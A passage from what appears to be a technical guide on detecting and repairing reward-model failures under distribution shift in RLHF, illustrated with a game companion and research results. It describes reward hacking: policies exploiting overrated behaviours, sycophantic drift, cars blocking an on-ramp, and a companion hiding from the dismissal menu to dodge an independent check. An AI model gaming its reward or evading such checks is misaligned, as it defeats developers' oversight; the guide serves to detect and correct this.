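The result also depends on which numbers go into the test. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) got the best detection by first using an already trained classifier to reduce each input to a shorter list of numbers. For a reward model, the natural equivalent is its embedding, the list of internal numbers from which it computes the score. A test on embeddings ignores irrelevant changes, such as a repainted wall, if the reward model ignores them, but it also misses important changes that the reward model never learned to represent.

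With enough data, a two-sample test flags almost any difference. With 100,000 clips per sample, the KS limit falls to 0.006, and a slightly brighter torch could be enough to exceed it. To see what changed, a studio can train a classifier to tell old clips from new ones and look at the clips it most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues found that such classifiers tend to help in judging whether a shift is harmful. The studio needs to act if the twenty most distinctive clips all show blocked doorways, but not if they all show the new torches.

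### Spotting unfamiliar clips one at a time

An out-of-distribution score rates each clip or response separately, so the studio can pick out the strangest ones and show them to playtesters.

The simplest scores use only the reward model's output. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, computed an "energy score" for each pair of responses:

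energy = −log(exp r(A) + exp r(B))

One detector flags data as unfamiliar when energy is high, which means that rewards are low. It was tested on English texts and summaries, some of which were translated into French, Spanish and German. The AUC was 0.63 when only the prompts were in another language, 0.73 when only the responses were, and 0.77 when both were. At a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of data correctly, the detector misclassified 60% to 72% of the other kind.

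One reason to expect weak results from this detector is that training on comparisons fixes only the gap between two scores, so nothing ties a high score to familiar data. Worse, a policy that exploits the reward model gets high scores, so the detector would treat its outputs as familiar.

Distances between embeddings avoid that problem. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built an alarm for overoptimisation in four steps:

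1. Collect responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean and covariance of their embeddings.
2. For each response from the current policy, compute the Mahalanobis distance from that mean. This is a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations between the numbers.
3. Convert the squared distance into a p-value with the chi-squared distribution, on the assumption that ordinary embeddings roughly follow a bell curve.
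4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. Ordinary responses should give about 1%.

In training runs on four language models, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply when outliers appeared. The outliers were consistently responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the original responses. Plain Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the two groups.

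However, Miao and colleagues' method depends on training the reward model with an information bottleneck, a penalty that pushes the embedding to keep only what helps predict preferences. In a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate exploitation. A studio therefore can't add this alarm to the reward model it trained for version 1.0 and would have to plan for it before training the next one.

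Disagreement within an ensemble is a more widely available signal. If five networks trained on the same comparisons all pick clip A, the pair is probably familiar, and if they split three to two, it may not be. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement to trigger an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. They replace the ensemble with one network whose last layer is a probability distribution, and draw many slightly different models from it. They then take a batch of familiar data, count how often each drawn model disagrees with the average prediction, and record the highest rate. They repeat this on many batches to measure normal disagreement. The alarm goes off when the highest rate on a new batch exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the recorded rates.

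Nguyen and colleagues designed the method to avoid raising alarms during harmless shifts, and they prove that it does so under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. They tested it on medical records and images, not reward models. Disagreement between the networks also can't reveal an error they all share, such as overrating blocked doorways.

### How much error a shift can cause

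None of these detectors estimates how wrong the scores might be. A standard bound does, given the reward model's error on its training data and the size of the shift. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply it to reward models with scores between 0 and 1:

average error on new data ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on training data

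The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new data has shifted from the training data. For each clip, let w be its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data. Then χ² is the average of w² over the training data, minus 1. If nothing has changed, w is 1 everywhere and χ² is 0.

The proof starts by weighting each old clip by w, which turns the old mixture of clips into the new one. The average error on the new data therefore equals the average, over the old data, of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square of w times the root-mean-square of the error, both taken over the old data.

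With a training error of 0.1 and a χ² of 3, the bound is √4 × 0.1 = 0.2. A χ² of 3 arises, for example, when the new clips all come from one quarter of the old range. In that quarter w is 4 and elsewhere it is 0, so w² averages 16 ÷ 4 = 4. The error can reach 0.2 if all of the old squared error fell in that quarter. The squared error averaged 0.01 over the whole range, so it would average 0.04 in that quarter, which corresponds to an error of 0.2 on each clip.

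Tang and colleagues prove that the multiplier √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a prompt part and a policy part. The prompt part is the root-mean-square of w for prompts alone. The policy part is the same quantity for the responses to a single prompt, taken at whichever prompt makes it largest. In a game, levels correspond to prompts. If players now visit only half of the old levels, and the companion uses only half of its old behaviours on each level, each part is √2 and the product is again 2.

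The split is useful because the two parts have different remedies. If the prompt part is large, the developer needs comparisons on the levels people now play, and if the policy part is large, comparisons of the companion's current behaviour or a tighter limit on how far it may move. A developer can also avoid most of the prompt part by choosing prompts carefully. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, says that prompts from outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers then used only prompts from the reward model's own comparison data, and left out mathematics because including it had lowered performance on a competition benchmark by 2%.

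The bound is less useful as a number to monitor. A single kind of clip that never appeared in the old data, such as one with a grappling hook, makes χ² infinite. The training error is defined relative to what people truly want, which comparisons don't reveal directly. Long responses also inflate the multiplier. If each of 100 words independently multiplies the average of w² by 1.05, the policy part is about 11.5, and a training error of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.15, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

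### Watching the scores

A reward model's raw scores are hard to interpret because training is meant to raise them and their level has no fixed meaning. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace each score with the share of a fixed reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They designed this for training, but it also suits monitoring, because the reference policy's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever reward model scores them.

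On that scale, the version 1.0 companion averages 0.5 by construction. If the current one averages 0.9, the reward model rates it above the old one 90% of the time, a figure playtesters can check. The studio can also run the old companion, unchanged, in the current game. If its raw scores change, the cause is a change in the game or its players, not further training.

Developers of language models often also track the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this measures how far a policy has moved but not whether the move was good. A policy can pick up a sycophantic tone, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, while barely changing the total divergence. A large divergence can also be harmless. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that an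 effective model should change the world it acts on, so some shift is evidence of success.

The survey describes another check that needs no labels, the Evaluator Stress Test, which makes controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training. If adding a compliment to an answer raises its score, the reward model has a weakness that the policy may soon learn to exploit.

An outcome measured independently of the reward model gives better evidence than any of these. In the dungeon game, it might be how often players dismiss the companion. If the average score climbs for a month while dismissals double, the reward model probably no longer reflects what players want. Scores and dismissals have different units, so the studio should watch the trend in the gap between them rather than its size. Outcomes can mislead too, since a very hard new level may cause dismissals that have nothing to do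 with the companion. Some outcomes also take weeks to arrive. The studio should keep dismissals out of the training reward. Otherwise the companion may learn to prevent them, for example by staying out of reach of the player's menu, and the check would no longer be independent.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Even a small batch of labels lets the studio check calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into ranges of confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each range with the share of correct predictions:

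ECE = sum over ranges of (share of predictions in the range) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the reward model predicts 100 comparisons. In 60 of them its confidence averages 65%, and it gets 39 right, or 65%. In the other 40 its confidence averages 88%, but it gets only 30 right, or 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 percentage points. The ECE is noisy in small batches because chance alone would often move the accuracy of those 40 predictions by five points.

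LeVine and colleagues (2023) measured how a reward model's accuracy and calibration change when the data shift. The study is old and its reward model was small by current standards, but it cleanly separates shifts in prompts from shifts in responses. The familiar data were in English, and translations of the same data served as the unfamiliar data.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
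| Familiar | Familiar | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses lowered the reward model's accuracy far more than unfamiliar prompts did, which partly points to a weakness in the model. LeVine and colleagues also replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. If a reward model can pick the better summary without the original text, it is presumably judging style.

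As random replacements made responses stranger, the reward model's accuracy at first fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavily garbled responses, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. A drop in average confidence therefore comes too late to be a good early warning. A policy in training usually moves a moderate distance from familiar behaviour, which is where this reward model was most overconfident.

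For years, researchers measured calibration on fixed datasets like this one. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured it on a policy's own answers during training. Their reward model is a language model converted to return the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, then froze it. They used these probabilities as rewards to train the policy, a small language model called Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with 256 answers per step. They also checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key, but did not use the results in training.

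Over the whole run, the converted model's ECE was 7.4%. A second run used the same underlying language model with the same adjustment, but took its verdicts from next-word probabilities, the usual method. Its ECE was 14.1%. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tracked the average reward minus the true share of correct answers. For the converted model, this gap stayed between −4 and −6 points, so the reward was slightly too low and showed no sign of overoptimisation. For the other judge, the gap was between −9 and −13 points.

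The calibration did not hold when the difficulty of the problems changed. In another run, the policy trained only on problems that it mostly got wrong. The reward model gave its answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked correct answers above wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.89, so a check on ranking would have shown little sign of the problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the error to the adjustment, which they had fitted on answers of mixed difficulty. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also lists difficulty among the shifts that degrade reward models, along with the subject and the format of the reasoning. A monitor should therefore compute calibration separately for each subject and level of difficulty.

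A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful. If 40% of answers are correct, a model that gives every answer a probability of 40% has an ECE of zero, even though it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which falls as the probabilities become better calibrated or more informative. It was 0.077 for their model and 0.106 for the other judge.

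It is less clear that better calibration trains a better policy. The two policies scored 76.8% and 75.5% on a test of 500 problems, a difference within the noise. The study trained one small policy model, once with each reward, and only on mathematics, where an answer key exists. A studio has no answer key for whether a companion is likeable, so it would need playtesters to supply the outcomes.

### Why preference drift stays out of sight

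When players tire of constant healing, clips of the same companion on the same levels look the same as before. Embeddings, energy scores, ensemble votes and reward scores are all computed from the clips, so no monitor built on them can detect the change, however much data it has.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined tool that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. A new microbe makes the disease much worse in children. The ages of arriving patients don't change, so a monitor that tracks only ages detects nothing, but one that also receives the true outcomes raises an alarm. Running both kinds of monitor helps to find the cause.

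| Have the inputs shifted? | Has the measured error risen? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A harmless change |
| Yes | Yes | New content or behaviour that the model scores badly |
| No | Yes | Preference drift, or a change that the model's inputs don't show |

The last row includes some physics patches, such as the heavier characters when the reward model reads only a position and a button.

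In practice, drift may have indirect signs. Players who have outgrown the healing probably also fight better, and a monitor may detect that improvement. But it would detect the same improvement if they still loved being healed, so only new judgements can show whether their preferences have changed. Those judgements are imperfect evidence, because people are inconsistent even when their views are stable.

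*Moral Change or Noise?* measured this inconsistency with a hard moral question. Participants saw pairs of imaginary kidney patients, each described by eight facts such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and chose who should receive the only available kidney. The plan was for five sessions of 60 pairs each, over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

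On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Simple models fitted to each person's choices in each session agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then trained preference models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, prediction error rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant when training used the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second. The rise was smaller for everyone else. Constant noise would make these 153 people equally hard to predict throughout, so either their views were changing or their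 answers were becoming noisier, perhaps because they were getting tired.

A developer should follow a real change of mind but ignore changes caused by fatigue. The more consistent participants also changed over the sessions, coming to rely on fewer facts about each patient, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps to save effort. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons. They also suggest pointing out contradictions to some of the inconsistent participants.

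Mistaking boredom for a change of taste does more harm in a hospital than in a game. Players would get a slightly worse companion until the next update, while a hospital would have a system that overlooks facts people consider important when they are paying attention. For a game, a reasonable rule is to follow a change in players' answers if it lasts across several sessions and the players stand by the new answer when they see it next to the old one.

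Repeated pairs also give the studio a baseline for how often answers differ when preferences haven't changed. A playtester whose chance of choosing the healing clip stays at 73% will give different answers on two occasions 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). The studio should therefore show some pairs twice in one session and again months later. If answers differ 39% of the time both within a session and across months, there is no sign of drift. Some of the playtesters also need to be the same people each time, so that the studio doesn't mistake a change of audience for a change in preferences.

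### Setting the alarms

A more sensitive threshold misses fewer shifts but raises more false alarms, and checking more often also makes false alarms more likely. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate runs every day and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. A team that gets a false alarm every month is likely to start ignoring alarms, including real ones.

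WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, uses a method that stays valid however often anyone checks for a change. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new case gets a p-value, which is low if the case is unusual compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which would then average 1, so the money isn't expected to grow. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and nine of those in a row turn one unit into more than 20. If nothing has changed, the probability that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even after years of daily checks. WATCH also reweights the earlier cases so that mild, harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger the alarm.

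A studio can also set the alarm to go off only when the reward model's error has grown by more than the studio will tolerate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, using a few human labels and many synthetic ones from a second model. Suppose the second model labels 1,000 comparisons, and by those labels the reward model is wrong on 20%. On a separate 100 comparisons, the reward model is wrong on 30% by human labels and 22% by the second model's. The second model appears to underestimate the error by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 28%. The alarm goes off when this estimate, minus a margin for chance, exceeds the sum of the old error, its own margin for chance and the tolerance. Because the human labels correct for the second model's bias, the limit on false alarms holds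 even if that model is poor, though the alarm will then be slower.

In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to the images that a classifier had to label. Each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled images. The classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the human labels raised it at about step 800, so with synthetic labels the alarm needed about 40 fewer human labels. A third monitor, which used no human labels, never raised the alarm in the period tested. All three monitors track the average error since monitoring began, so a long healthy period delays the alarm, which is a reason for a studio to restart the count with every patch.

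Responding to an alarm from a label-free signal should take little effort, because many alarms will be false even when the signal is good. Suppose something harmful happens in 5 weeks out of 100, and a signal catches 80% of the harmful weeks but also goes off in 10% of the others. It will raise about 4 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are real. That is enough to justify an hour of playtesting, but not replacing the reward model.

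A small, permanent sample of human comparisons, drawn at random from current play whether or not anything looks wrong, provides a check on all these signals. At an illustrative 40 comparisons a week, by the sample-size calculation for formal tests, the studio would have enough data to detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% after about three weeks, and a fall from 75% to 70% after about twelve. The sample is slow to reveal small problems, but it can reveal preference drift and errors shared by every model in an ensemble.

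Playtesters should also judge some flagged clips and some of the highest-scoring ones. The studio has to count these separately, since they don't represent ordinary play. After each alarm, it can record whether people disagreed with the reward model more than usual. If a signal has gone off ten times but accuracy had fallen only one of those times, its threshold is too low. If the random sample shows a fall that no signal caught, the studio can check the stored clips to see which threshold would have caught it and how many false alarms it would have caused.

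## Correcting the old model with few or no new labels

When an alarm turns out to be real, the studio can sometimes keep most of the old reward model and repair it with few or no new comparisons. The repairs range from adjusting only the model's confidence to changing its scores wherever they mislead the policy.

### Rescaling the confidence

Suppose that after an update the companion's reward model still orders clips as well as before, but people agree with only 73% of the predictions it makes with 88% confidence. Dividing every score by 2 lowers that confidence to 73%. This is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. To choose the temperature, a developer tries different values on labelled comparisons held back from training and keeps the one that makes people's choices most probable.

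A single number takes few labels to fit; *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 questions. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) adds a separate temperature, kept between 0.5 and 5, for each type of question that has at least ten labelled examples. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing prompt, so a studio could likewise fit a separate temperature for each kind of level.

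A single temperature can't correct confidence that is too high in one range and too low in another. Isotonic regression, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes, replaces the single divisor with a step function that maps scores to probabilities. The steps can be any height as long as the function never decreases.

None of these methods can repair a wrong ranking, because they never put a lower score above a higher one. If the model scores a blocked doorway 1 point above a healing, a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence in that mistake from 73% to 62%, but the blocked doorway still scores higher. This temperature halves every score, which has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy. That can slow overoptimisation, but training still pushes the policy towards blocking the doorway.

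The studio also has to repeat the rescaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that a mapping fitted on an early version of a policy stops being valid as training changes the scores.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

If the reward model's ranking has got worse because the policy now behaves differently, the old comparisons may still contain enough information to fix it. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama show how to refit a reward model on those comparisons without new labels.

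A simple reward model whose score is a straight-line function of the companion's distance from the player shows why the first fit goes wrong. Players want the companion about 5 metres away. The version 1.0 companion usually stayed closer than that, so in most of its clips more distance was better, and the best-fitting line slopes upwards. Training the companion with that line pushes it out to 10 metres, where the line should slope downwards. Another million clips from version 1.0 would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

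Real reward models are far more flexible, but none reproduces human judgement exactly, and the training data determine where each one is accurate. Even with unlimited comparisons of the first policy's outputs, training finds the best fit for those outputs, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's outputs.

The remedy is to count each old pair according to how often the current policy would produce it. For responses A and B to a prompt x, the importance weight is

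w = [π_new(A|x) / π_old(A|x)] × [π_new(B|x) / π_old(B|x)]

If the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to produce A and twice as likely to produce B, the weight is 8. Training then multiplies the penalty for that pair by 8. In the distance example, the few old clips from beyond 5 metres get high weights and tilt the line downwards.

The full ratio also includes how often the prompt occurs and how likely people are to prefer A. Both cancel because the method assumes that neither has changed. The method therefore can't correct for preference drift, and it would need another ratio to correct for a change in which levels people play. In a game, the probability of a clip also depends on the dynamics, which cancel only if the patch didn't change them.

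### What reweighting costs

Unequal weights waste data. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted pairs would carry the same information:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If four labelled pairs have weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 65.5, so the effective number of pairs is 10² / 65.5, or about 1.5. Although the studio paid for four comparisons, the refit depends mostly on one playtester's answer.

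Reweighting a large dataset leaves about 1/(1 + χ²) of its information, where χ² is the same measure of shift that bounds a reward model's error on new data. With a χ² of 3, 1,000 reweighted comparisons carry about as much information as 250 unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove a related bound, in which the refitted model's error can grow in proportion to the largest weight. Because such bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, a largest weight of 8 requires about 64 times as much data as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

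Weights for text can become very large because they multiply over every token (a word or piece of a word). The longest chat responses in the experiments had 106 tokens. If the current policy makes each token in such a response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 176 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000.

To prevent this, the researchers raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1, called the flattening exponent. An exponent of 1 keeps the full correction and 0 removes it. They used 0.001, which turns a weight of 31,000 into 1.01. They also compared the current policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, which caps the weight at 10 before flattening and about 1.002 afterward.

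With these settings, no pair counts for noticeably more than before, so the correction has to come from giving less weight to pairs that the current policy would almost never produce. A pair must become about 10⁹⁷ times less likely before its weight falls even to 0.8. That can happen in long texts, for instance if each of 212 tokens becomes about a third as likely, but the correction is still much weaker than the theory describes.

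### The staged procedure and its results

In theory, the developer should refit the reward model after every update to the policy. That would take too much computation, so the researchers work in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to the old comparisons and train the policy on it for 100,000 responses.
2. Calculate how likely the current policy is to produce each old response, and refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
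3. Train the policy on the refitted model for another 100,000 responses. The KL penalty now measures the distance from the policy at the start of this stage instead of from the original policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if further stages still help.

A larger "gold" reward model labelled 278,496 pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's output to a reference answer.

| Task and language model | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
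|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on chat are small, and every row except the first comes from a single run. In another test, the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, and the win rate on summaries rose from 57% to 70.4%.

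Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL penalty in step 3. In one comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Keeping the old reward model and only moving the penalty reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. These are single runs too, but the result is consistent with the weights being nearly equal. Weakening the original penalty did worse than the full method.

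The extra computation is modest. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight graphics processors, compared with 549 for standard training. The developer must also know how likely the first policy was to produce each response in the data, which is a stricter requirement. A studio should therefore archive the version 1.0 policy along with its comparisons. It can't reweight a purchased dataset without the models that wrote the responses.

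### When there is nothing to reweight

Reweighting can't make up for missing clips, such as those of a new grappling hook. Language models avoid this problem in theory because they give every possible response some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear among a few hundred thousand pairs.

The average of the unflattened weights can show this gap, but the effective number can't, because it is computed only from existing pairs. If the old data cover everything the current policy does, the average should be close to 1. If half of the companion's current clips contain the hook, only a quarter of random pairs have no hook in either clip, and the average falls to about 0.25. The studio needs new comparisons for the other three-quarters.

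### Sharpening distinctions among new outputs

As a policy trains, its reward model may give different responses to the same prompt increasingly similar scores, which leaves the policy with little guidance about which is better. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, respond to this with a method called MetaRM. It uses the old comparisons and a supply of unlabelled responses from the current policy. Each training step works as follows:

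1. Measure how far apart the reward model's scores are for several new responses to the same prompt.
2. Make a temporary copy of the model and adjust it slightly so that those scores move further apart.
3. Test the copy on a batch of old comparisons and calculate the change that would make it fit them better.
4. Apply that change to the original model and discard the copy.

The procedure favours a reward model that can separate the new responses and still agree with the old labels.

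Dou and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, they adapted the reward model to the latest policy's responses and then trained the policy again. Human judges compared the trained policy's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, on 100 prompts per task. The table shows the percentage of wins, with ties counted separately.

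| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 69 |

With 100 prompts, the final drop on any one task could be due to chance, but all three tasks show a drop. A developer should therefore evaluate each round independently and stop when results no longer improve.

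Against standard PPO training, the best round won 67% and lost 5% of the comparisons on helpfulness, and won 54% and lost 27% on summaries. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the best round was picked after seeing the results. The researchers also adapted a reward model to prompts from outside its training data. The resulting policy beat standard PPO on 39% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 18%. For harmlessness, it won on 40% and lost on 26%.

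MetaRM's weakness is that larger differences between scores are not necessarily more accurate. If the reward model scores a blocked doorway slightly above a healing, pushing the two scores apart makes the error worse, and only the old comparisons can prevent this. Dou and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same on held-back old comparisons, but they did not measure it on labelled pairs of new responses. Some new responses may also get similar scores because they are equally good. The better win rates are evidence that the method helped on these tasks, but a studio can't assume it would help with a companion that has already learned to exploit its reward.

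### Correcting the reward where it goes wrong

Once the policy is exploiting an error, the studio needs some new judgements, though it may still be able to keep the old reward as a base. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction g to an existing reward:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = old reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

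In preference-based reward repair (PBRR), the correction g starts at zero. In each round, the developer trains a policy on the repaired reward and asks people to compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as the version 1.0 companion. The developer then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

The fit uses the usual penalty for predicting people's choices badly, plus two terms that pull the correction g towards zero. One term applies to both episodes in pairs that the old reward ranked correctly, and the other applies only to the preferred episode in pairs it ranked wrongly. This makes lowering the worse episode's score the easiest way to fix a wrong ranking. The researchers chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour.

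Suppose the old reward gives 8 for blocking a doorway, 7 for luring monsters away and 5 for healing. Players like luring best, then healing, then blocking. The policy trained on this reward blocks doorways, the reference policy heals, and playtesters prefer the healing. PBRR lowers the score for blocking to below 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the next policy lures monsters away. If it had raised healing to 9 instead, the next policy would have healed like the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a small grid world when they removed the two extra terms.

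PBRR can miss good behaviour that the old reward underrates. If players would like a warning shout even better than luring, but the old reward gives it only 2, no policy tries it. Playtesters prefer luring to healing and the reward ranks them the same way, so the repair stops. The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free preferences and does not guarantee the best possible behaviour.

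The PBRR experiments used four simulations with flawed hand-written rewards. In one, a reward for average traffic speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars could not join. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, pairing every episode from one policy with every episode from the other.

| Simulation | Episodes from each policy per round | Comparisons per round |
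|---|---|---|
| Traffic, grid world | 19 | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, except that one alternative matched it in traffic. The number of comparisons is a poor measure of human effort, though. Judges would have to watch only 38 episodes to make 361 comparisons, but most were full episodes rather than the one- or two-second clips in the Atari work. Comparisons that reuse the same episodes also provide less information than independent ones.

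New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds came close to the best achievable performance in traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns. Training for longer kept or improved the results in traffic and lockdowns, but eventually made the insulin policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the policies trained during the repair. A studio that plans a long final run should use equally long runs during the repair.

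The old reward must also contain some useful information. PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the grid world when it started from a randomly initialised network, and the researchers suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. The quality of the reference policy mattered less, since a random one worked about as well.

None of these experiments started from a learned reward model or changed the environment between rounds, but the method could in principle fix the two-door example. After the swap, the policy goes left into E, a random reference policy sometimes goes right into G, and playtesters prefer G. Lowering the score for "left, arriving in E" below −9 makes the next policy go right. Because g can depend on the room reached, the correction need not penalise going left after a later patch swaps the doors back.

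### Adapting to a person from a few examples

Correcting a reward model for preference drift also requires new judgements, but not always retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on choices by many people. The transformer can then predict a new person's choice by taking a few of that person's earlier comparisons as input, without changing its weights.

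For a simplified transformer, the paper proves that learning from choices alone can leave an error that no number of examples removes. Response times help because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the paper's model of decision-making, doubling the score gap from 1 to 2 raises the average choice, on a scale from −1 to 1, only from 0.46 to 0.76. The average choice divided by the average response time rises in proportion to the gap, from 2 to 4.

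In an experiment on food choices, accuracy with 16 examples from unfamiliar people was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. A game can easily record response times, though a distracted playtester may look undecided. The studio would also have to train this kind of model in advance, and the method does not correct for changed dynamics.

### Matching the repair to the change

Any repair that changes the scores produces a new reward model, which must pass the retraining test before being used to train a policy for release. The last column of the table below gives the main reason to move on to new comparisons or a full refit.

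| What has changed | Repair to try first | New labels | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is wrong but the ranking is right | Rescaling | Up to about 1,000 comparisons | The ranking is wrong too |
| The policy favours behaviour that was rare in the old clips | Off-policy corrected reward modelling | None | A few pairs carry most of the weight, or the old policy is lost |
| The policy's new outputs get nearly equal scores | MetaRM | None | The remaining differences point the wrong way |
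| The policy exploits an overrated behaviour | PBRR | Hundreds to thousands of comparisons per round | The old reward is uninformative, or it underrates the best behaviour |
| Actions have new outcomes | PBRR in the new version, so far untested after a patch | Hundreds to thousands of comparisons per round | Many scores depend on the old dynamics |
| New content or actions appear in no old clip | New comparisons that include them | Depends on how many there are | The old model can't accept them as input |
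| Players or their tastes have changed | In-context adaptation, if the studio has trained for it | About 16 choices per person, with response times | The studio has only an ordinary reward model |

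## Collecting new labels and retraining, with the costs

If players' tastes have changed, or the old comparisons contain nothing like a new grappling hook, the studio needs new comparisons and usually a new reward model. It also has to decide what to do with the old comparisons, reward model and policy.

### Four rounds of retraining

One refresh rarely lasts, because the policy trained on the new reward model will change its behaviour again. Many developers of language models therefore repeat the whole cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, made the first systematic study of how overoptimisation develops over such rounds. Each of their rounds had three steps:

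1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. A reference reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response, in place of a human judge.
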